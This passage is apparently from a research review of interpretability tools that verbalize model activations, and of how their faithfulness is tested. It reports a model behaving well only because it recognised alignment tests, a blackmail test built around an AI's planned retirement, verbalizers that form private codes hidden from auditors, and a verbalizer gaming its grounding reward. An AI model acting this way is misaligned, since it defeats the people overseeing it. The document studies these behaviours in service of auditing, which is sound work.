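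The same goes for algorithms that run across several layers. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens shows 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end. An NLA trained on one layer would capture at most part of this sequence. The lens doesn't show how the model multiplies, so researchers have to examine the parts that do the calculation to find out.

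### Reading the neurons themselves

The case for going back to those parts gained support in late 2026. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% of these ends have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The exact shares depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that apparent mixtures usually come from a neuron's job expanding during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

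Earlier labelling methods mostly examined what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what the neuron does when it fires. It adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its strength, to the residual stream, and the Jacobian lens can translate that vector into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". The neuron's automated description, generated with Choi and colleagues' method, doesn't include the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

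Understanding a model's neurons would not make its activations readable, though. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks models use nearly perpendicular directions to fit more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions, but don't do the same in their neurons. If so, features still overlap in the vector an NLA describes, even if the neurons that write to it are readable.

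### Agents that experiment on the network

Those who favour reading neurons also want to use language models, but as experimenters. An agent doesn't receive an activation and translate it. It changes the network or its input, observes what happens, and writes a description that others can test by running more experiments. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used agents in this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested the descriptions as follows:

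- Given only a description, another model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy.
- Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Models used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

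The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other passages in that test were random text. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a different function related to tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would score well against random text even though it misses this exception. The 73% is better evidence because it measures whether the description can substitute for the neuron.

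Reading every active neuron would still be a huge task. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That leaves 320 active neurons per layer for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor would need a language model to summarize so many neurons, and the summary could also contain made-up claims. But unlike an NLA explanation, it would come with a list of the neurons it was based on, which the auditor could switch off to check it.

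Auditors can also use neurons to examine a model's weights, which contain a backdoor even when no trigger is present. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons chosen by an agent or a simple search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

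### Answering through named concepts

Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise between readers and simpler tools. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, a learned bottleneck first reduces the activation to a few active concepts, and a language model then answers questions from those concepts alone. Like activation oracles, the system is also trained to reproduce nearby text.

The advantage of the bottleneck is that every answer has a short list of possible causes. An auditor who doubts an answer can remove a concept from the list and ask again. But the concepts need accurate names, which brings back the labelling problem, and the model that answers can't use any information the bottleneck drops. That model can also still make its own inferences. Given "Dublin" and "Gaelic football", it could answer that the user is Irish even if the target never drew that conclusion. The auditor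 could trace the guess to those two concepts, but the bottleneck wouldn't prevent it.

### Judging tools by their usefulness

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind considers understandability the wrong test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and judges methods by how well they do on it.

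Nanda, Engels and colleagues' main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stresses that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only once these have failed.

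They learned this partly from SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how a smaller error would affect anything the team wanted to do. The team expected classifiers built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but when it finally tested them, they mostly didn't. SAEs also failed to help in the NLA team's auditing test. The same criticism applies to NLAs, because their FVE also measures reconstruction.

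On this view, an opaque reader is acceptable if it finds problems that simpler tools miss. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains how Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards similar priorities over the year to December 2026. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that this standard rewards whatever beats the baseline, whether or not anyone understands the model better as a result. It argues that NLAs fail both tests, because nobody can trace an explanation to part of an activation and the verbalizer can fabricate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before working it out.

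The two sides disagree most about cases where no one knows the right answer. Tasks can test a tool only when the answer is known, as with a model organism. If the tool reports a hidden motive in a new model, the auditor has no known answer to compare the report with. A tool that shows its working lets the auditor check how it reached the report, which a good record on earlier tasks does not.

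## Whether explanations report the activation or guess from the text

Suppose a language model reading a report of a chess game has reached the words "Anna moved her bishop". An NLA's verbalizer receives the activation at "bishop" and writes that the text is about chess and that Marta is attacking. This explanation gets the theme right but the name wrong. The table compares it with two alternatives, using invented errors.

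| Explanation | Squared error | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Marta | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.13 |
| Chess, Anna | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.13 |
| Sailing, Marta | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.26 |

The reconstructor produces an equally good vector from either name, so training makes both chess explanations more likely by the same amount. Training would correct an explanation that gave the topic as "sailing", but it would never correct the name "Marta". The verbalizer keeps naming people because the warm-start summaries named people, and the penalty for drifting from the warm start discourages it from stopping.

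The name may make no difference to the reconstructor because the activation doesn't contain one. In that case, even "Anna" would be a guess that matched the text but not the activation. Or the activation may contain the name, but in a part too small to affect the score. The dispute over faithfulness is largely about how much of a real explanation comes from the activation, like "chess", and how much is guessed, like "Marta".

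### Checking claims against the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied false claims, or confabulations, in their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran it on ordinary documents and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims in the NLA's explanations that could be checked against each document. Haiku judged whether the document supported each claim and how specific the claim was. Haiku made some mistakes, so small differences in the results mean little.

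In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims still had some connection with the text. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

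Explanations are more likely to be right about themes than about details such as names, partly because claims about themes are vaguer. Themes also seem easier to find in the activation, since a passage's topic affects the model's predictions at almost every token, while a name from three sentences back may not matter at the token under study.

True claims were also more likely to recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. This is probably because the target model carries a fact it is using from one token to the next, whereas the verbalizer makes up a new detail each time. Auditors can use recurrence as evidence that a claim is true, but a false claim can also recur if the theme suggests it, such as the name of the most famous king of the right dynasty.

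They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both results hold on average but are too noisy for an auditor to use in deciding which claims in a single explanation to believe.

Training did not make explanations more truthful, though one might expect it to if true claims help the reconstructor more. The rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat throughout training, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage invention. The Qwen2.5-7B NLA from *How robust are natural language autoencoders* became less truthful. Claude Opus 4.8 rated 21% of the NLA's claims as plausible after the warm start and 7.6% at the end of training,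 even though it was told to be generous with partial credit. The Qwen NLA had an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the much more truthful Opus NLA.

The chess example suggests how an explanation can help reconstruct the activation and still contain false details. Deleting "chess" makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer learns to keep the word, but this does not train it to replace "Marta" with "Anna".

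Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found better agreement when they compared explanations with the SAE features active in the same activation. The features supported most explanations. But features tend to represent broad concepts, and the claims in the explanations are often narrower, so this agreement is better evidence for the explanations' themes than for their details.

### Changing one claim at a time

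Deleting a claim shows whether its words carry any information, but not whether the reconstruction depends on what the claim asserts. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing single claims to false alternatives, such as one name to another, and leaving the rest of the explanation alone. The reconstruction score was

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other texts. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers r by more than a threshold, for which the paper tries three values.

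The edits have to be precise for this to work. Dingeto's first model got only 68.4% of them right. In most of the incorrect edits, it also rewrote nearby text, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. A second model, Gemma-4-12B, got 99.3% right.

Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

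Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds because the reconstruction score doesn't detect everything an activation contains. In a separate check, the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test misses claims at the same rate, a rough guess at the true share would be 7.5%. Explanations also repeat information, so the remaining text can make up for one altered name.

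The more reliable finding is that the activation contains little specific information. After correcting for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts about the text with about 6% accuracy and its gist with 18%. Averaging the activations over many tokens raised the accuracy for gist to about 50%. Dingeto also used the logit lens on 316 false claims, looking for the true value, which was a single token in each case. That token was among the top 50 candidates in 0.6% of cases at the NLA's layer and in 10.1% near the end of the model. A nonlinear probe might recover more, but it seems that the verbalizer usually invents a name because the activation doesn't contain the real one.

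### Hidden codes

The reconstructor ignores the false claims discussed so far, but it can also learn to depend on a false claim if the verbalizer always writes it for the same kind of activation. Such a private code would give good reconstructions but misleading explanations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewording explanations without changing their meaning. If information were hidden in the choice or order of words, these changes should destroy it. Paraphrasing and translation into French lowered the FVE only slightly. So did shuffling the bullet points, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered the FVE much more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of a code because both edits remove information. Still, contradictory claims can't all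 be true, so the reconstructor may have been using some of the false ones.

Dingeto got similar results on the released Qwen NLA. The explanations kept 89% of their reconstruction score when paraphrased, 83% when words were replaced with synonyms, and 4% when the content words were masked. The score therefore depends on the explanation's meaning rather than on surface patterns in the text.

Dingeto did find private codes in a sandbox where the truth about every activation was known. Small transformers learned to predict stories built from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded each activation between the third and fourth slots, so it could not contain the activity or the ending. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror and would paint, and this explanation scored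 0.94. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" to another word lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing the true name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01.

Codes like this appeared in all five standard training runs, across this scenario and a similar one set in a marketplace. In the slots with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

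To check that these codes were private to the two models, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. In the coded slots, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop can't be explained by the new reconstructor being worse overall.

The two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Rewording did little harm to the Claude NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested or to the Qwen NLA that Dingeto tested. The codes come from a sandbox whose template forces the verbalizer to fill every slot, even for events that haven't happened yet, and a slot with nothing true to report can carry other information. A verbalizer writing ordinary English can leave such events out. The warm start can't fully explain the difference, because the sandbox verbalizers also began by training on correct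 descriptions.

The papers also used tests that detect different things. Rewording an explanation can rule out a code that depends on the wording, but not one that depends on the meaning. For example, if "market" has come to stand for a certain kind of activation, a paraphrase might change it to "bazaar" and a French translation to "marché", and a reconstructor that understands language could still decode it. Replacing the reconstructor with an independent one can detect both kinds of code, but Dingeto's evidence on the released NLA comes from rewording.

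Some evidence suggests that real NLAs use false statements in this way. The NLA with the false warm start, described earlier, is the most extreme case. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, reports that about 90% of names, numbers and quotations were false. Yet replacing them all with others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the themes and style lowered it by 0.072. On Anthropic's public NLAs, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

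This result seems to contradict Dingeto's 2%, but replacing every name at once removes the repetition that protects against a single change. The result also doesn't show that the explanations use a private code. In one example, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment", which removed the true information that the text is about maps. Even a false name can be a good clue to the topic, and a reconstructor that relies on that clue uses the name much as a person would.

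### Training the target model to be readable

To fix this, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the Qwen NLA's verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up both times, but the share of grounded claims in the independent audit was 2.5% and 2.0%, compared with 2.1% before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Dingeto also trained the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions. At every strength tested, this removed information that probes could previously read. A reconstruction lacks whatever the explanation left out, so an activation that moves towards it loses that information too. The target's predictions were no worse, so its developers wouldn't have noticed the loss from its ordinary performance.

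*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* is more optimistic about rewards. It added a bonus for the share of names and numbers in an explanation that appear in the source text. Over 800 steps this share rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE didn't fall. The verbalizer doesn't receive the source text, so it may have started reporting names from the activation that it had previously left out. But it could also have raised the share by giving fewer names and numbers, or by choosing ones more likely to appear in the text. The bonus also counts only exact matches.

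Dingeto's own solution, RECAP, changes what the target model stores. Developers choose some content in advance and attach small linear predictors, called heads, to one of the target's layers. The heads have to predict that content from the activation while the target trains:

total loss = next-token loss + w × head loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts relative to ordinary prediction. The correct answers for the heads come from the text, so the target can't make the heads accurate by discarding information. The heads also have to keep training with the target. Dingeto found that a fixed probe's performance falls to near chance within 1,500 further training steps as the target's internal format shifts.

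With RECAP in the sandbox, new probes could read all of the chosen content, and new verbalizers described it correctly nearly every time. No codes appeared in any of the five runs. RECAP raised next-token loss by 0.001 nats, so the probability the model gives to the correct token fell by about 0.1% on average. The verbalizers still made up endings for the stories, but the reconstructions didn't depend on those endings.

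The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the heads to predict which of them had appeared recently. New probes for whether a word had appeared reached an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without RECAP. The model's next-token loss rose by about 0.01 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, which lowered the average probability of the correct token by 13–18%.

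New verbalizers benefited less than the probes. Their claims that a word had appeared were right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. Their explanations included 29% of the words that had appeared, up from 7%. False claims that the reconstructor relied on were still common, and the verbalizers did not match the probes even with a larger reconstructor or a direct reward for truth.

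An auditor could therefore use the probes to check the verbalizer. Dingeto tested this by replacing true words in explanations with false ones, each time choosing the false word that least harmed the reconstruction score. This avoided about 87% of the penalty from a random false word, so the score was nearly useless for detecting the change. The probes still distinguished false words from true ones with an AUC of 0.95 in the RECAP model, compared with 0.51 in the ordinary model.

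However, this protection covers only content chosen beforehand. The RECAP model had no advantage for words outside the list. Its readability mostly disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the heads, although applying them every tenth step preserved most of it. RECAP also has to be part of the target's training, which an outside auditor doesn't control. It guarantees only that the information is present. When Dingeto altered the chosen content in the activation, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

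The larger drawback is that an auditor who knows what to look for could already train a probe. An NLA is appealing because its explanations may include something no one thought to ask about, and RECAP can't make such a claim more trustworthy.

### Readers compared with a model that sees only the text

A reader doesn't receive the text that the target processed, but it may recover some of the words from the activation and then guess the answer from them, as any language model could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using a copy of the same model that receives the text and the question but no activations. If a reader doesn't score higher than this control, its score isn't evidence that it reports anything the target added to the text.

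On questions from earlier studies of readers, such as which currency a country uses, trained readers did no better than models given only the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, a reader trained on LatentQA questions and the text-only model both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B, the trained reader averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. Answers had to appear within 20 tokens, which probably put the wordier text-only models at a disadvantage.

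The reader must have used the activations despite the tie, because it had no other information to work from. It may have recovered the input text from them and answered from that. Millicent Li and colleagues trained another model to turn Llama's activations back into the input text, and an ordinary copy of Llama, given only this recovered text, also averaged 64%. The recovery worked well with activations from every token but less well with activations from only one. An NLA reads one token's activation, so it has less text to guess from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this makes a verbalizer less able to add inferences of its own.

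In a stricter test, Millicent Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food. They varied whether the target or the reader had learned the facts. The table shows the LatentQA reader's average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Facts | Target knows them | Reader knows them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | Yes | No, but can guess | 33% |
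| Same facts, shuffled between people | Yes | No | 4% |
| Made-up names and answers | Yes | No | 0% |
| Made-up, larger set | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Made-up, larger set | No | Yes | 27% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the reader adds information of its own. The target had never learned these facts, so a reader that reported only what the target had learned should have scored zero. Instead, the reader scored slightly higher than it did when the target had learned them. The larger set has at most ten possible answers to each question, so random guessing would score at least 10%, but the rest presumably came from what the reader itself had learned. When the facts were shuffled, the reader's answers matched the original, more typical facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

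These results come from 8-billion-parameter models and readers trained only on LatentQA. The later activation oracles did better on a similar test, though they still got most answers wrong. Readers can therefore extract some knowledge that the target has and they lack, but not reliably.

NLAs face the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all five of the tasks they used to track progress during training. Researchers can use those tasks to compare NLAs, but not to show that an NLA finds anything that isn't apparent from the text.

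*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, a forum post from June 2026, applies a text-only comparison to NLAs. Three open models answered competition maths problems without writing out any working, and the NLAs explained the activation just before the answer. Reconstructions from these explanations were no better than reconstructions from explanations made up from the problem and the model's answer, although some of the real ones looked like reasoning. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), for example, the explanation for Gemma-3-27B mentioned the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2.

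An explanation that seems to reveal the cause of a mistake may be a guess from the text. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The explanation said that Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of these. But when the researchers gave Gemma the problem and its answer and asked it to make up explanations, three out of ten also mentioned Carmichael numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 also guessed this cause easily.

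These NLAs were also poor at reconstructing activations from maths problems. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single fixed vector was usually closer to the original activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. A better NLA might therefore succeed, but the comparison still shows that plausible reasoning in an explanation is weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

Activation oracles sometimes outperform text-only controls. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle scored 0.45 out of 1 at predicting the tokens before a point in a model's reasoning, while a language model given the tokens that the oracle's activations came from scored 0.20. At predicting the tokens that came next, the oracle scored 0.38 and the language model scored 0.30. The oracle was getting information from the activations, though much of it may have been about earlier text.

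### Tests in which the text and the activation disagree

A test can distinguish reading from guessing only in cases where they lead to different answers. Millicent Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs that the target model and the reader model answer differently. If the reader switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

A stricter test would give the same text to two copies of a model that have learned different facts. For example, researchers could teach one copy that an invented woman plays chess and the other that she sails, then have both process a sentence that names her without mentioning either hobby. A guess from the text would be the same for both copies. If the reader's explanations mention chess for one and sailing for the other, the difference must come from the activations.

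The rigged calculator described earlier comes close to such a test. NLA explanations suggested that Opus was relying on its own answer, 491, rather than the tool's. But 491 is the correct answer, so the verbalizer could have recovered the arithmetic problem from the activation and solved it itself. Activation oracles did badly on a cleaner test, the matched complete and incomplete puzzles, because their verdict almost never changed between the two versions.

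One test for NLAs, proposed in the maths study, is to count how many explanations a model would have to make up from the text before one gave as good a reconstruction as the real explanation. If it took thousands of attempts, the real explanation probably wasn't a guess, provided an independent reconstructor had ruled out a private code.

A failure on any of these tests would be hard to interpret unless researchers also showed that the activation contained the information being tested. The target model may have learned a fact without representing it at the token whose activation the reader receives, in which case even a perfect reader could not find it there. In the study of invented people, a linear probe averaged only 25% on the larger set of facts, about the same as the reader.

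## How an explanation can be tested when there is no answer key

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But an NLA explanation from the same run included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check this explanation against the truth, because nobody can observe what the model believed.

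Other claims are easier to check. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates claims about the input text from claims about what the activation encodes and claims about the whole computation, such as what the model plans or intends. Anyone can confirm from the conversation that the engineer is called Kyle, but not that the activation represents a test, let alone that Opus declined because of one. However, an auditor who has the conversation needs a reader only for what the conversation doesn't show, so a reader is least useful for the claims that are easiest to check.

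The reconstruction score can't replace an answer key because it is only weakly sensitive to whether a single claim is true. Denamganaï found this even for claims about the text. Another model rewrote explanations from a released Qwen NLA to make one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Across 35 conversations, the original explanation gave a better reconstruction than the altered one 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%. Compared with explanations of other conversations, the original gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true, but NLAs are often wrong about details, so some of the 60.2% may come from comparing one false claim with another.

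### Questions with known answers

The five tasks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to track training have known answers. They cover facts such as a user's gender or occupation when the context makes it clear. In the task that uses hints, as Bazzani and Mossing describe it, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marks the right answer in some transcripts and always marks a wrong one in others. The task tests whether the NLA's explanations correctly report which, and the researchers know the answer because they placed the squares.

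A low score on such a test is hard to interpret. The Opus NLA's score on the classification test rose only from 83% to 86%, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The activation may not contain the missing information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. The small gain also means that most of the NLA's score came from the warm start.

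High scores are ambiguous too, because a model that read the full text would probably also do well. The hint test, for instance, is about a pattern that anyone could find by reading the questions.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that the target model can't or won't report. They collected blog posts, old books and student essays whose writers' age group, historical period or native language they knew, and removed any that gave the answer away. They then had Qwen3-8B guess the answer either from the text or from NLA explanations of its own activations, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, it guessed better from the explanations. This is good evidence that the explanations contain something Qwen doesn't report when asked. But the verbalizer may have inferred these facts from traces of the writer's style, since it has had so much practice at describing texts. Claude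 Opus 4.8 identified them much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone, which shows that the text contained clues a model better at reading prose could use.

An experiment can supply the answer to a question about causes. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with a square beside the right option, then one with a square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed its square and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the square had caused the error. A judge had to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the square had caused the error, in 438 cases where it had and 438 where it hadn't.

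Predicting what a model would have done with a different prompt is much closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the results are less encouraging. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the NLA helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about this. They also cite another 2026 study, in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

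Bazzani and Mossing's last test comes closest to testing what Qwen believes. Qwen has to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers keep the cases in which it invents the fact and doesn't admit it. They then look for phrases in the explanations, such as "mock license records", that suggest Qwen knew the record was fake. Only about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts contain anything similar. The researchers know that Qwen made up the fact, but they don't know whether Qwen represented it as made up. The verbalizer could have recovered the tool's failure and the invented record from the activations, then inferred for itself that the record was fake. Scores also varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use this test to compare NLAs.

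### Changing what the model should believe

Researchers can't observe whether Opus thinks it is being tested, but they can make it more or less likely to think so. If NLA explanations reflect the model's belief, they should mention testing more often when that belief is more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this in three ways. Each time, they took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in a transcript and had a grader check the NLA explanation of each token for signs of evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as aware if the grader found such signs in at least one explanation. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

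The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with real use. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its programming tool, Claude Code, two counted as showing awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% rate as a rough noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus never wrote that it might be in a test.

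The floor is uncertain because two positives out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from real use. Evaluations also look different from ordinary requests, so the verbalizer could have recovered the kind of task from the activation and recognised the benchmark itself, even if Opus had not. For example, one explanation counted as showing awareness, from a well-known programming benchmark, was "Consistent with swebench task format".

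For the next experiment, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. Awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting keeps the task the same, but a verbalizer that guesses from the text would also mention testing less often when the text looks less like a test.

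Steering leaves the prompts unchanged. The researchers recorded activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing, subtracted those for a matched prompt, and added the difference at every layer while Opus answered. Adding this vector, scaled to a tenth of a typical activation's length, raised awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all of them. The vector had these effects even on general-knowledge and science questions where Opus never wrote about being tested.

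Guessing from the prompt can't explain that result, so of the three experiments, steering best shows that the explanations depend on the activation. But the researchers added the vector at the layer the NLA reads, so they were partly testing whether the verbalizer could report a concept they had just inserted. The result makes it more plausible that explanations from unsteered runs report the model's beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do.

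The blackmail test was the exception. It was the only evaluation on which Opus wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA measure was lower than the rate of written mentions. One reason is that the measure sampled only 50 tokens from replies several thousand tokens long. However, even the explanations of tokens right next to a written mention didn't express awareness of being tested. A written mention is about the nearest thing to an answer key for this question, so auditors shouldn't treat a lack of explanations that express awareness as evidence that a model suspects nothing.

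The size of the measure also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation had the same independent probability p of a positive, the chance that a transcript counts as aware would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when p = 0.1% and about 39% when p = 1%. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the 39% to 87% without any change in the model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that Opus thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. They also don't claim that NLAs are the only way to measure this, since a probe or a follow-up question to the model might also work.

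### Editing the explanation and steering the model

If the word "rabbit" in an explanation describes something that Opus uses to choose a rhyme, then changing it should change the rhyme. This is the idea behind the couplet experiment described earlier, which worked about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation h at the end of the first line:

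Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the added vector, which is as long as the activation itself at α = 1. From α = 0.5 upwards, Opus no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, but together they made up less than 80% of the total because some of the output partly broke down. For example, one line ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

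The edited explanation contained the words "mouse" and "house", so the vector may have made those words more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd number. Opus always gives an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The researchers took explanations of the token at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the resulting vector over five explanations, added it at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times.

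Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind, and all its answers were numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief about the reward that Opus holds before it chooses a number.

However, the vector may have merely erased the information about the reward. Opus gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so erasing that information would have the same effect as turning the reward into a penalty. A random vector doesn't control for this, but changing "reward" to an unrelated word would. The behaviour also varies with the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even tiny numerical differences in how the model runs. The experiment didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

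Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a larger test on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which often stops to check its work when solving maths problems. The last paragraph of each NLA explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced this paragraph with a fixed text that predicted either a doubt ("Wait, let me double-check that.") or the next step of the solution, and steered the model once with the difference. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began with a doubt, at 200 paragraph breaks of each kind.

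| Place of steering | No vector | Random vector of the same length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before a paragraph starting "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Both edits changed the model's behaviour in the direction their wording suggests, and the random vector had little effect. Vitenko used a low strength, α = 0.25, because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

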